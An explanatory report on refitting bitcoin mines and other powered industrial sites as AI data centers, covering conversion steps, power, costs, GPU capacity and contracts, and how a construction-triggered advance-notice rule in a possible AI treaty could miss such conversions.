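# Conversion of cryptocurrency mines and other industrial sites into AI data centers, and how an advance-notice rule could cover it

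## What is a site conversion, and how could it slip past a rule on new construction?

A site conversion refits an existing site to house AI chips, the processors (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) that companies use to train and run AI models. Since 2023, many of these sites have been bitcoin mines. A mine already has a large working connection to the electricity grid, which is often what a new AI data center waits longest for. Owners of other industrial property, including retired power stations, have started converting their sites too.

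Researchers have proposed international agreements on AI under which states would report where their AI chips are and let others check. No such treaty is in force. If a future treaty required notice only when somebody starts to build a data center, a converted site could begin running AI without anyone having to give notice.

### Data centers and bitcoin mines

*What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, describes an AI data center as a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Epoch AI tracks the largest of these data centers. The computers stand in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a data center that does other work. Fans can't easily remove that much heat from so small a space, so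 modern AI data centers usually run liquid through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers outside the building release the heat.

A bitcoin mine is also a building full of computers, but its mining machines (ASICs) can do only one kind of calculation. They repeatedly guess at a number that lets their owner add the next batch of transactions to bitcoin's public ledger and collect new coins as a reward. A conversion therefore has to replace every machine, though it can keep the land, the power connection and sometimes the building. Mines are also more basic than data centers. Creative Strategies' *From Bitcoin to AI* explains that miners deliberately built them with little backup, often with one or two transmission lines and a few transformers, because an outage costs a mine little beyond some lost revenue.

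Operators measure both kinds of site in megawatts (MW), using two figures. Gross power is all the electricity a site can draw, including what goes to cooling and losses. Critical IT load is the part that reaches the computers. Helios, a former bitcoin mine in West Texas, is owned by the digital-asset company Galaxy and leased to CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. Galaxy announced in 2026 that it had handed over about 200 MW of gross power there, or 133 MW of critical IT load. The gross figure is about 50 percent above the IT figure, at the top of the 20 to 50 percent range that Epoch AI gives for large AI data centers.

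The effect of any size limit would depend on whether it measures gross power or critical IT load. A 150 MW threshold would cover the first phase of Helios under the first measure but not the second. The ratio between the two also varies from site to site. IREN's *Prince George*, a page on one of the company's Canadian data centers, gives a capacity of 50 MW and a ratio of total power to computer power of only 1.1, which would leave about 45 MW for the chips.

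Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* estimates that even the 133 MW at Helios supports the equivalent of 160,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. By Epoch AI's count, the company xAI trained its 2025 model Grok 4 on about 100,000.

### Why the connection can take longer than the building

Before a large new electricity user can connect, the grid operator studies whether the lines and power plants can carry the extra load, and often someone has to build a substation or reinforce the network. According to the World Economic Forum (2026), a new connection takes four to ten years in many regions, while developers typically plan and build an AI data center in two to three years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), drawing on Epoch AI's data, gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation.

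Waits for a grid connection vary widely by location. *Large Load Reform* (Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist) reports that developers in some parts of the United States wait as long as seven years. The wait in Texas appears shorter. An analyst at the asset manager CoinShares, cited by ETF Trends, put the median there at one and a half to two years, with roughly 430 gigawatts of proposed projects in the queue in June 2026. The Texas grid operator has since decided to audit hundreds of data center proposals before continuing its connection study (Walton 2026), which includes about 300 data centers of 75 MW or more. Worldwide, IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that grid constraints could delay around 20 percent of the data center capacity that companies plan to build by 2030.

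So the connection is slow often enough, and uncertain enough, to make a powered site valuable, even though it is not always the slower part. A powered site is land or buildings with a working high-capacity connection, and a developer who takes one over skips the queue for whatever power the site already has. This advantage could shrink, because in June 2026 the US federal energy regulator ordered six grid operators to show that their rules connect large users fast enough. However, Majkut and colleagues expect a piecemeal modernization over several years. For now, the queue gives AI developers a reason to seek sites that somebody else connected for another purpose.

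### What advance notice is for

A notification regime is a set of rules requiring states or operators to report specified facilities or events. They usually report through a declaration, a formal statement to a treaty body of what they have and where. The first is normally a baseline declaration, which lists what exists on the day the regime begins, and later reports record changes to that list. Advance notice is a report of something before it happens.

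Advance notice of an AI data center gives other states time to ask what the site is for, inspectors time to arrange a visit, and both sides time to settle how to monitor the chips before they run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-technology verification method that could be used immediately. A state reports its chips, and foreign inspectors visit the data center, count them and set up security cameras. After that, the main task is to make sure the chips do not leave. The method depends on a trustworthy first count. If inspectors arrive after a site has been running for half a year, they can still count the chips, but they have to reconstruct what the chips did in the meantime.

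*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months, so half a year is long enough to matter. It divides verification into checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second part requires that inspectors can account for every known AI data center and that there are no hidden ones. A converted mine that no rule required anyone to report would be neither clearly known nor clearly hidden, because its neighbors, utility and shareholders might all know about it while it was missing from the treaty body's list.

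### How the gap opens

On an empty field, a developer secures land and power, obtains permits, clears the ground, builds and fits out the data center, and installs the chips. A rule triggered by the building permit or ground-breaking produces a notice near the start of the physical work. Given the construction times above, the treaty body would have between one year and three and a half years to act.

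A bitcoin mine went through the same steps years earlier for another purpose, so it already has a substation and a power contract. If the mine was running when the regime began, it did not belong in a baseline declaration of AI data centers, because it had no AI chips. Later the owner signs a hosting contract, an agreement to house and power another company's computers. Workers replace the mining machines with AI chips and upgrade the cooling and electrical equipment. Some of this may need local permits, depending on the place and the extent of the work, but nobody breaks ground or applies to put up a new building, so the operator can start running the AI chips without violating the rule.

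A site conversion is a change of use, the legal term for when a site starts to serve a different purpose, with or without building work. A rule on construction does not cover a change of use.

Outside observers who watch for construction face a similar problem. When Epoch AI measures how fast companies build, it dates the start of a project from visible land clearing or construction, which it confirms with satellite images or local permits. It assumes that a site begins operating about 150 days after the roof is finished, the time a crew typically needs to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. A converted building already has a roof, so the easiest conversions may take little longer than those 150 days. xAI reportedly took 122 days to install its first Colossus cluster in a disused factory in Memphis.

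The gap may be less serious than it sounds. Large AI sites are hard to hide because their cooling equipment has to be outdoors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large ones are. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips and their supply chain than look for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. With a reliable register of chips, a conversion would be detected when chips were shipped to an old mine.

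Both points are fair, but they concern detection more than warning. A satellite analyst who notices new chillers may suspect a conversion but has no right to ask questions. A chip register would give better information, but chips are delivered near the end of a conversion, when most of the time that advance notice is meant to provide would be gone. Scher and Thiergart themselves recommend watching data centers as well as chips.

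### Four kinds of conversion

The size of the gap depends on how much building work a conversion involves and on what the site was used for before.

The plainest case is the refit of an existing building. Helios began as a 180 MW bitcoin mine, according to The Block's *Galaxy delivers 133 MW of critical IT load to CoreWeave*. Galaxy turned a mining building there into an AI data hall. Data Center Dynamics' *CoreWeave leases another 260MW capacity from Galaxy in Texas* gives the building's size as 126,000 square feet. Epoch AI dates the start of the work to the end of May 2025 and expected full operation at the end of August 2026. Within three months of the start, its analysts could see pads for backup generators and steel frames for chillers. Other refits may involve less visible construction. IREN, which also began as a bitcoin miner, cools the GPUs at its Prince George site with air. The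 site covers 12 acres and has more than 23,000 GPUs installed or on order, well within the "thousands of AI chips" that concern Baker and colleagues. In May 2026, IREN (2026) announced a five-year contract to run air-cooled Nvidia chips in 60 MW of existing data centers at Childress, Texas. A rule on new construction would probably produce no notice of such a project.

New halls on a site that already has power are easier for a construction rule to cover than a refit, because building them involves breaking ground. The second phase at Helios is new construction next to the old mine. It is planned at 260 MW of critical IT load, almost twice the size of the refitted building, and Galaxy expects to start delivering halls in the first half of 2027. Whether a rule would cover it depends on the wording. "Construction of a new data center" might not include another building at a data center that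 is already running, and an operator with a reason to avoid giving notice would read it that way, whereas "construction of any building intended to house AI chips" would include it.

A dormant site is a powered site that is idle or little used but that its owner could bring back. TeraWulf, another mining company, has secured long-term control of a retired coal plant at Cayuga, in New York State. TeraWulf said on an earnings call that the site has room for up to 400 MW and that the grid equipment is already in place. Reviving a coal plant would probably require breaking ground for new halls, but reviving a shuttered cryptocurrency mine might not. Dormant sites pose a particular problem for the baseline. Lists of working data centers and working mines would both leave them out, so the treaty body would have no earlier entry against which to notice a change.

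The last kind of conversion is a change of tenant or workload with no building work. Epoch AI notes that even after a data center is complete, outsiders often can't be sure who is using the computers. It lists CoreWeave as the owner of the chips at Helios and OpenAI as the user, but marks OpenAI as speculative. If another AI developer took over there, the site would look the same. A change of workload can be just as hard to see when the chips are flexible. CoreWeave started out mining Ethereum, which was mined largely with GPUs until it abandoned mining in 2022. Unlike bitcoin mining machines, GPUs can move to AI work with a change of software. A rule on construction or chip installation would miss these changes. But a rule broad enough to catch them could be a heavy burden, because companies that rent out computing change customers all the time.

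A real site may fit more than one case. CARNM's *Data center developers are zeroing in on a new target* names TeraWulf, Soluna Holdings and Hut 8 among the miners with recent deals to convert old facilities, put up new buildings on existing sites or run AI beside their mining operations. The Energy Mag's *EIF's Megawatt Verdict* (2026) reports that a panel at an industry conference called the mixed arrangement the "mullet", with AI in the front and bitcoin mining in the back. The mine earns money from the grid connection while the developer prepares the site, and the conversion follows if an AI tenant signs a better-paying lease. The owner may not know whether there will be a conversion until the lease is signed, so it is hard to say when a duty to give notice should begin.

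## How is a bitcoin mine turned into an AI data center?

A conversion keeps the mine's land and grid connection and replaces almost everything between the substation and the computers. At Helios, one of the best-documented cases, the work took about 13 months from start to handover. The budget was about $9 million per MW of gross power, not counting the chips. At many other sites, the owner leaves the mining buildings alone and builds new data halls beside them.

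### Ending the mining

The owner first has to decide when to stop mining. Galaxy wound down its Helios mine before refitting it, according to The Block. Core Scientific, one of the largest bitcoin miners, is converting more gradually. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025, an annual report to US regulators, sets out a plan to convert all ten of the company's sites within three years. The company will keep mining at sites under conversion only to meet its power commitments and a few remaining contracts. Utilities increasingly demand minimum payments or levels of use, partly to stop companies from reserving power they aren't ready to use. Running the old machines can therefore help the owner keep its power connection during construction, so a site that is still mining may be well into a conversion.

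Some mines also house machines that belong to other companies. Core Scientific usually signs these customers for one to three years, so an owner can wait for the contracts to run out or pay the customers to leave early. Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Miners Restructure Power and Evict Rigs for AI* (2026), an AI-generated summary of company filings, reports that Hut 8 told American Bitcoin, a mining company it controls, to vacate about 200 MW within 45 days. American Bitcoin expects about $243 million in return, most of it spread over three years. That is about $1.2 million per MW before any building work, though a company might not pay an unrelated customer the same price.

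Workers then remove the mining machines, which the owner can sell or move to another mine. Core Scientific was running about 151,000 of them at the end of 2025, about 20,000 fewer than a year earlier.

### Why the machines have to go

A mining machine runs only one calculation, SHA-256, which turns any input into a number that looks random. It tries trillions of slightly different inputs a second until a result is small enough to win the reward. Manufacturers build the steps of this calculation into its circuits. AI work is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which takes programmable chips with a lot of fast memory and fast links to other chips. A mining machine has none of these, and new software can't add them.

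A mine can manage with so little backup power because each guess is independent of the last, so a machine that loses power loses only the guesses it would have made in the meantime. Miners can even save money by accepting outages. Core Scientific, for example, buys some of its electricity under interruptible contracts, which let the supplier cut it off during shortages. In a large AI training run, by contrast, thousands of chips repeatedly wait for one another's results, so an outage stops all of them and the developer loses any progress since the last save. The building's owner may also face financial penalties for service failures.

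Cooling is the other big difference. A mine can usually rely on fans and outside air, and if one machine overheats and shuts down, the others keep running. AI chips sit much closer together. According to Core Scientific, AI racks draw 50 kilowatts or more, compared with 5 to 15 in traditional data centers. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack. IREN's Horizon 1, a new AI building at its Childress campus in Texas, is designed to allow for 200 kilowatts per rack, according to Data Center Dynamics' *IREN plans 75MW liquid-cooled AI data center in Texas*.

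Not every conversion needs liquid cooling, because an owner can stay under the limit by spreading the chips out. IREN's air-cooled site at Prince George has about 2 kilowatts of computer power for each GPU, so a 30-kilowatt rack there could hold about 15 GPUs, compared with 72 in a liquid-cooled rack. The owner needs more floor space but can keep a simpler building. This method isn't limited to small sites or old chips. IREN ordered more than 50,000 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs for air-cooled data centers at Childress and at Mackenzie, in British Columbia (IREN, 2026).

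### What the owner keeps and what it replaces

| Part of the site | What usually happens to it |
|---|---|
| Land | Reused, sometimes extended |
| Transmission lines and substation | Reused; upgraded if the site will draw more power |
| Power contract | Reused, with new terms if the supply was interruptible |
| Mining machines | Removed |
| Buildings | Refitted, demolished, or left standing beside new halls |
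| Power distribution to the racks | Mostly new |
| Batteries and backup generators | New |
| Cooling | New if liquid, upgraded if air |
| Fiber connection | Reused or upgraded |
| Physical security | Upgraded |
| AI chips and their network | New |

TeraWulf, for example, ran a bitcoin mine on the grounds of a former coal plant at its Lake Mariner campus in New York State, and is now adding AI buildings there. *Inside an Accelerated AI Data Center Project*, Data Center Richness' account of a visit to the site, reports that TeraWulf kept a substation and two 345-kilovolt lines that once carried the coal plant's output. Most of the other equipment is new. One building needs 5,600 tons of steel, partly to hold dozens of cooling units on its roof. Power equipment arrives in large prefabricated blocks that the supplier has already tested. The blocks include uninterruptible power supplies, which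 use batteries to keep computers running in an outage until generators start. The cooling water circulates in a closed loop, and TeraWulf does not use the coal plant's old intake from Lake Ontario.

The new electrical and cooling equipment can take longer to arrive than to install. Core Scientific reports waits of 12 to 18 months or more for high-voltage transformers, switchgear, generators and advanced cooling systems. An owner who wants to finish within about a year therefore has to order some of this equipment before work on the site begins, or already have it in stock.

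A converted mine needs better security and may need a faster fiber connection. A mine sends and receives very little data, so a remote one can run on a modest connection, while an AI data center has to move training data and customers' requests. Fiber is less of an obstacle at some mines. In a 2024 announcement, Core Scientific cited access to high-bandwidth fiber as one reason that more than 500 MW of its mines could house other kinds of computing. Security has to improve because the equipment inside becomes much more valuable. IREN, for example, agreed to buy about $5.8 billion of GPUs and related equipment for a single customer at Childress.

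### Refits and new halls

The old building often does not survive the conversion. *Meet 'Captain Keel,' the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner* (Tully, *Fortune*, 2026) describes how Ben Gagnon, now chief executive of the former mining company Bitfarms, concluded in 2023 that it should demolish its mines, sell the machines and supply power to new plants on the same land. The company has since renamed itself Keel Infrastructure. Soluna, another miner, plans to redirect the power that now runs two of its Texas mines to new AI buildings, according to Basis Desk.

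A project that officially counts as a renovation can still involve heavy work. Core Scientific registered its project in Denton, Texas, with the state as a renovation. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) lists the scope as "Convert bitcoin mining buildings into data centers", plus a new office building, at an estimated cost of $635 million for about 479,000 square feet. The city also approved a 43-acre expansion that would double the size of the site, according to The Real Deal's *Core Scientific to Convert Bitcoin Mining Site to Data Center* (2024). Core Scientific later had to correct its accounts because it had overstated the value of property it had committed to demolish for its conversions.

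Nobody seems to have published a count of refits against new halls, but a rough estimate is possible for three large campuses:

- At Helios, the refitted building provides 133 MW of critical IT load. The later phases, which are new construction, bring the total under contract to 526 MW, so about a quarter is a refit.
- At Childress, IREN is putting 200 MW of critical IT load for Microsoft into four new buildings, Horizon 1 to 4. Its separate contract for air-cooled chips uses 60 MW of existing data centers.
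- At Lake Mariner, Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026) lists five new AI buildings that should reach 436 MW of IT power. The only older building in AI use is a 2 MW hall that began as a test site for crypto mining.

Together, the three campuses have about 195 MW in existing buildings and 1,030 MW in new ones, so refits make up roughly a sixth. The estimate includes unfinished buildings, and three campuses are not a fair sample. Including Core Scientific would raise the share, because it describes much of its work as converting existing facilities. But even if all 590 MW it has leased to CoreWeave were in refitted buildings, which is unlikely, refits would make up only about 43 percent of the total. Smaller mines might be different, but at the large sites most of the AI capacity is in new buildings that a well-worded construction rule could cover.

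### How much power reaches the computers

Some websites claim that a conversion loses about half of a mine's power to cooling and redundancy. Company figures point to about a third.

| Project | Gross power (MW) | Critical IT load (MW) | Share reaching the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helios, first phase (refit) | 200 | 133 | 67% |
| Helios, all three phases | 800 | 526 | 66% |
| Childress, Horizon 1 (new building) | 75 | 50 | 67% |
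| Pecos, Texas (Core Scientific) | 300 | 200 | 67% |
| All ten Core Scientific sites | 1,426 | 920 | 65% |

The Horizon 1 row assumes that the 75 MW in IREN's original plan was gross power. The 200 MW for Pecos is a target reported by the financial news site Parameter.

Chillers, pumps and fans use some of the missing third, and transformers and batteries lose a little more as heat. The owner also has to leave a margin so that the cooling can keep up on the hottest afternoon of the year and spare equipment can take over when something fails. On a cool day the overhead will be lower. Prince George, with its ratio of 1.1, loses only about 9 percent, probably because it uses air cooling in a cold climate. That ratio may describe typical use, though, rather than the worst case.

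A mine uses a much smaller share of its power for overheads than an AI data center does, because it needs little equipment beyond its computers and fans. If the owner can't get a larger grid connection, the AI data center will therefore have less power for its computers than the mine had.

### How long it takes

Estimates of 12 to 24 months for a conversion are about right, and single buildings tend to fall near the bottom of that range. Epoch AI dates the start of work at Helios to the end of May 2025, and Galaxy announced 13 months later, in early July 2026, that it had delivered the first phase. Core Scientific's registration for Denton allowed 14 months, and the company expects to convert Pecos in about 12. The shortest schedule is for a single hall at Denton, where Core Scientific plans to fit out the inside of an existing building between September 2026 and May 2027, at an estimated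 cost of $110 million, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026).

Whole campuses take longer. At Denton, the latest planned completion date is two and a half years after the first registered start date. Core Scientific had leased 590 MW to CoreWeave by early 2025 but was billing for only 120 MW of it at the end of that year.

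Keeping the old building doesn't appear to save much time. Horizon 1, a new building, took 14 months from the start of construction in June 2025 to Microsoft's acceptance in August 2026, according to *IREN*, an entry in Baxtel's data center directory. The Helios refit took about as long, although IREN had originally hoped to finish Horizon 1 in 2025. Epoch AI gives 12 months for the first new AI building at Lake Mariner. TeraWulf now wants to complete three much larger ones there in under a year, with 1,200 to 1,600 contractors on site each day and work continuing around the clock.

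Building a data center from scratch takes longer than converting a mine, mainly because of the wait for a grid connection. Core Scientific says a conventional large data center takes 18 to 24 months or more from choosing the site to switching on the power, excluding that wait. Conversion might save six months to a year of this time, so Core Scientific's 2024 claim that conversion could be up to 50 percent faster is possible but optimistic. The existing grid connection can save far more time, though a site that already has power may still face some wait. TeraWulf's chief operating officer, Sean Farrell, told Data Center Richness that a grid study may take one or two years.

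### What it costs

The commonly quoted cost of $8 million to $10 million per MW fits Helios if it refers to gross power. The law firm Milbank (2025), which advised Galaxy, describes a $1.4 billion loan and $350 million of Galaxy's own money for the first phase. That totals $1.75 billion, or $8.75 million per MW of gross power and about $13 million per MW of critical IT load. Applying the $8 million to $10 million range to critical IT load would therefore underestimate the cost by a quarter or more. These figures are budgets, and they may include financing costs as well as construction.

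Core Scientific said in 2024 that it believed converting some of its mines would cost less than building new data centers. The costs at Helios only weakly support this. Milbank (2026) describes a $3.5 billion bond issue for the second phase, which is new construction. That is about $13.5 million per MW of critical IT load, not counting any money Galaxy adds itself, so the new buildings cost more than the refit, but perhaps not by much. IREN's early plan for Horizon 1 was much cheaper, at $300 million to $350 million, or $6 million to $7 million per MW of critical IT load. That estimate was made before construction began, though, and the final cost may have been higher.

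The purchase price of a mine is a small part of the cost of converting it. Galaxy bought Helios for $65 million in 2022, less than 4 percent of what it later budgeted for the first phase of the conversion. A developer saves little money by starting with a mine and buys one mainly to get power sooner.

The chips cost more than the site. The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026) puts GPU spending for the four Horizon buildings at $5.81 billion, or $29 million per MW of critical IT load. That is more than twice the cost per MW of the converted data center at Helios.

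### How many GPUs a mine could hold

The four Horizon buildings also suggest how many chips a converted mine could house. IREN reportedly plans to install about 76,000 GPUs in their 200 MW of critical IT load, which is about 2.6 kW per GPU, or 380 GPUs per MW. This is more than a GPU uses by itself because it includes a share of the other processors, networking and storage, as well as some unused capacity. At this rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would need 190 kW, close to the 200 kW that IREN designed for. IREN's executives gave a similar figure on a 2025 earnings call published by Fintool, saying that 160 MW in British Columbia could hold more than 60,000 GPUs of the same type.

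A mine with 100 MW of gross power would support a critical IT load of about 67 MW, enough for roughly 25,000 GPUs in 350 racks. This assumes that the owner stops mining completely, the utility supplies the full 100 MW to the AI data center without interruptions, two-thirds of that power reaches the computers, and the tenant installs the same GPUs as IREN. At Helios's cost per MW, the site would need about $875 million, and at IREN's prices the GPUs would cost another $1.9 billion.

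The number of GPUs a mine can hold depends a good deal on the assumed power losses. If half the power went to cooling and redundancy, the same mine would hold 19,000 GPUs. If it matched Prince George, an air-cooled site with more than 23,000 GPUs installed or on order for 50 MW, it could hold about 46,000, though of different types. Even a 10 MW mine could hold about 2,500 GPUs under the original assumptions.

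The type of chip matters even more for computing power. At Epoch AI's estimated ratio for Helios, 67 MW would power chips equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. Epoch AI projects almost twice as much computing power per MW for the fourth building at Lake Mariner, which probably houses Google's AI chips. With those chips, the same mine would have the computing power of nearly 160,000 H100s. A treaty threshold set in megawatts would therefore allow more unreported computing power as chips improved.

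## How much AI capacity is being built on former mining sites?

Former bitcoin miners have signed contracts to supply about 5.7 gigawatts (GW) of critical IT load for AI, mostly in the United States. By November 2026 they were running about 0.8 GW of it, nearly all at former mines. At least a third of the contracted capacity is at former mines, but the totals also include capacity on land that the companies bought for AI.

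### From the first deal to the leases of 2026

Ben Gagnon concluded in late 2023 that Bitfarms should leave mining, but according to Tully, he was then considering industrial power users in general as customers. In March 2024, Core Scientific agreed to refit a site in Austin, Texas, and rent it to CoreWeave, an AI company. "Suddenly, we saw who the right customer was," Gagnon recalled. Core Scientific and CoreWeave signed much larger contracts later that year. Sandmark's *Bitcoin Miners' AI Deals Top $100bn, Filling Void Left by Mining Revenue* (2026) puts Core Scientific's potential revenue from CoreWeave at more than $10 billion.

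Gagnon became chief executive of Bitfarms in July 2024, while a rival miner, Riot Platforms, was attempting a $930 million hostile takeover of the company. On April 1, 2026, Bitfarms became Keel Infrastructure and moved its legal home from Canada to the United States. Riot dropped its bid and later turned to AI as well. In August 2026 it leased 191 MW at its Rockdale site in Texas to the AI developer Anthropic for 20 years, according to Insider Monkey's *Riot Platforms (RIOT) & CleanSpark (CLSK)*. Because an owner can change its name and legal home partway through a conversion, a treaty register would have to track sites rather than companies.

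The contracts grew quickly. IREN's five-year agreement with Microsoft, signed in late 2025, is worth about $9.7 billion. Four leases from the summer of 2026 total about $44 billion, according to *Bitcoin Miners Have Signed $114bn of AI Leases* (Bizouati-Kennedy, 2026). In two of them, TeraWulf leased about 401 MW to Anthropic and Core Scientific leased about 530 MW to the chipmaker AMD. The other two are at CleanSpark's campus in Sandersville, Georgia, and at Tydal, Norway, where the landlord is the mining company Bitdeer.

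Mining became less profitable over the same period. In April 2024 the bitcoin network halved miners' reward for each new batch of transactions. It does this about every four years, and the next halving is due in early 2028. The price of bitcoin then fell from a record of about $126,000 in October 2025 to about $56,000 in early December 2026. Miners worldwide earned about $1.12 billion in May 2026, 26 percent less than a year earlier, according to figures from the asset manager VanEck that Sandmark cites.

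Company accounts show that mining had become a bad business. Core Scientific (2026) earned $21.5 million from its own mining in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $33.7 million on it, including $17.9 million on electricity. Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln* reports that IREN's mining revenue fell from $67 million to $28 million in a single quarter, while its revenue from AI computing rose from $71 million to $200 million. Mining revenue fell partly because IREN is choosing to move its power to AI. TeraWulf wants to stop mining by the next halving. A rise in the bitcoin price might slow further conversions, but it would be unlikely to reverse those already under 15- or 20-year leases.

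### What the industry totals count

By July 23, 2026, the research firm Bernstein had counted more than 20 AI deals by miners, covering about 7.5 GW of gross power, according to *Three Bitcoin Miners Control Two-Thirds of Sector's AI Deals* (2026). The miners had delivered around 600 MW, or 12 percent of the contracted critical IT load. That implies about 5 GW of critical IT load under contract, which is the usual two-thirds of gross power.

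The article values these deals at $133 billion in one place and more than $150 billion in another. The smaller number covers only hosting contracts and matches the sum of the eight company totals in the article. The larger one adds AI cloud agreements, under which a miner buys the chips itself and sells computing. IREN, the biggest miner in that business, is not among the eight companies. EconoTimes' *IREN Reports $200 Million in AI Cloud Revenue as Mining Income Slips* (2026) gives IREN's contracted revenue as $20.3 billion in November, up 22 percent from the previous quarter. That implies about $16.6 billion in the middle of the year, which is close to the difference between the article's two totals.

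Sandmark, a financial news site, gives a less reliable total of more than $114 billion. It published this figure on July 7, the day after TeraWulf announced its Anthropic lease, and repeated it on August 18. Between those dates, miners announced the other three summer leases, together worth about $25 billion, so the August total should have been closer to $140 billion.

The August article also says that miners have built roughly a quarter of the leased capacity, twice Bernstein's share. That estimate comes from a VanEck report of June 16, before any of the four summer leases. VanEck expected the share to fall before it rose. But new leases probably explain only part of the difference. If 600 MW had been a quarter of the total in June, the miners would have had 2.4 GW under contract then and 5 GW five weeks later. TeraWulf's lease to Anthropic accounts for only 0.4 GW of that increase. VanEck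 and Bernstein probably counted different companies or measured power differently.

Hut 8's contracted AI leases rose from $26.6 billion in Bernstein's July count to $35.4 billion in early December, according to Basis Desk. Bernstein's hosting total rises to about $190 billion with the addition of this increase, the later leases to AMD and Anthropic, Bitdeer's Norwegian lease and IREN's November figure. This total is potential revenue over many years. It is a poor guide to computing power because IREN's cloud prices include chips, while a hosting contract usually covers only the building and its services.

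### Signed, under construction and running

The table combines Bernstein's July list with later company results. The megawatt figures are for critical IT load, although Riot's may be gross power. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Operator | Site | Tenant | Contracted (MW) | Running (MW) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Digital | Several | Several | 1,410 | – | July 2026 |
| Core Scientific | Denton and others | CoreWeave | 590 | 485 | November 2026 |
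| Core Scientific | Five sites | AMD | 530 | 0 | July 2026 |
| Hut 8 | Several | Several | 949 | – | July 2026 |
| TeraWulf | Lake Mariner, New York | Mainly Fluidstack | 438 | 102 | September 2026 |
| TeraWulf | Justified, Kentucky | Anthropic | 401 | 0 | November 2026 |
| Galaxy | Helios, Texas | CoreWeave | 526 | 133 | July 2026 |
| Cipher Digital | Black Pearl and Barber Lake, Texas | Amazon Web Services, Fluidstack | 493 | Some | July to November 2026 |
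| IREN | Childress, Texas (Horizon 1 to 4) | Microsoft | 200 | 50 | August 2026 |
| Riot Platforms | Rockdale, Texas | Anthropic | 191 | – | August 2026 |

The contracts in the table total about 5,730 MW, of which 770 MW, or 13 percent, is running. The true share is somewhat higher because some figures for running capacity are missing. Cipher, for example, received its first rent at Black Pearl in the third quarter and expected to open more halls there and at Barber Lake by the end of the year, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026).

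About 1,250 MW more is under construction, including the rest of Core Scientific's work for CoreWeave, the second phase at Helios, three more Horizon buildings at Childress, two buildings at Lake Mariner, and Justified, where workers were driving foundation piles in November (Griffin, 2026, *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). For the remaining 3,700 MW or so, nearly two-thirds of the total, the only evidence in these figures is a signed contract. Some of that capacity is surely under construction too, because Applied Digital and Hut 8 hold so much of it.

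"Running" is imprecise here, because companies usually report the capacity that earns rent, and the chips can be on before the rent starts. In its results for the end of 2025, Core Scientific said it had energized about 350 MW for CoreWeave, but it was billing for only 225 MW at the end of March 2026. At Lake Mariner in November, the tenant's equipment was installed and switched on in two halls of the fourth building, but TeraWulf was not yet collecting rent on either. If the four halls are the same size, those two would add 84 MW to the 102 MW in the table. If a notice rule relied on the start of a lease, or on the megawatts that companies report to investors, regulators could therefore learn of a site after the AI chips were already working.

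The AI capacity operating on former mining sites is growing fast. Core Scientific was billing for 120 MW at the end of 2025, 395 MW at the end of June 2026 and 485 MW by early November. Basis Desk's *Core Scientific Q3 Colocation Revenue Hits $215M* (2026) reports that the company had almost finished delivering its first contract. TeraWulf expects to have 438 MW running at Lake Mariner by the end of March 2027, more than four times as much as in September.

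The later contracts are less certain because, as Bizouati-Kennedy points out, they depend on permits, grid connections and heavy borrowing. TeraWulf alone had $5.7 billion of debt in early 2026. Tenants may also need less of the miners' space as they build their own data centers, on which Anthropic plans to spend $50 billion. Bernstein's analysts are more confident, saying that miners tend to deliver on time and are good at managing construction and power equipment, though they also recommend the sector's shares to investors. Even if half of the unbuilt capacity were never built, the miners would have about 3.2 GW, four times what they were running in November.

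### Former mines and new land

A contract with a former miner doesn't necessarily involve converting a mine. Five entries in the table are at former or current mines: Core Scientific's sites for CoreWeave, Lake Mariner, Helios, Childress and Rockdale. Together they account for about 1,950 MW, or 34 percent of the contracted capacity. This total may be slightly too high, because it assumes that all of Core Scientific's work for CoreWeave is at former mines.

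TeraWulf's Justified campus, which accounts for 7 percent, was never a mine. The remaining 59 percent belongs to Applied Digital, Hut 8, Cipher and the AMD leases, whose totals don't separate old mines from new land. Some of that capacity may well be at mines. Hut 8 ordered American Bitcoin to vacate 200 MW, which suggests that Hut 8, at least, wants to use some of its mining power for AI.

While converting its mines, Core Scientific also paid about $233 million for land and power rights in Hunt County, Texas, according to its results for the first quarter of 2026. In the same results, it said it expects the site to support about 430 MW of gross power. The Texas grid operator has approved a schedule for connecting the site. A data center there would be new construction, so an ordinary construction rule would cover it even though the owner is a former miner.

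Old mines can also grow far beyond their original size. Core Scientific plans to add 1.5 GW of gross power at Pecos, where its current target is 300 MW. If it succeeds, five-sixths of the power at this "former mining site" will be capacity that the mine never used. Bizouati-Kennedy reports that three of the four summer leases involve substantial new construction, which also suggests that refits will make up a smaller share of later projects.

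The capacity that a construction rule would be most likely to miss is therefore much smaller than the headline totals. The refits at Helios, Childress and Lake Mariner come to about 195 MW, or 785 MW including all of Core Scientific's work for CoreWeave. That is between 3 and 14 percent of the contracted total, though refits at other companies could raise that share.

### Compared with data centers worldwide

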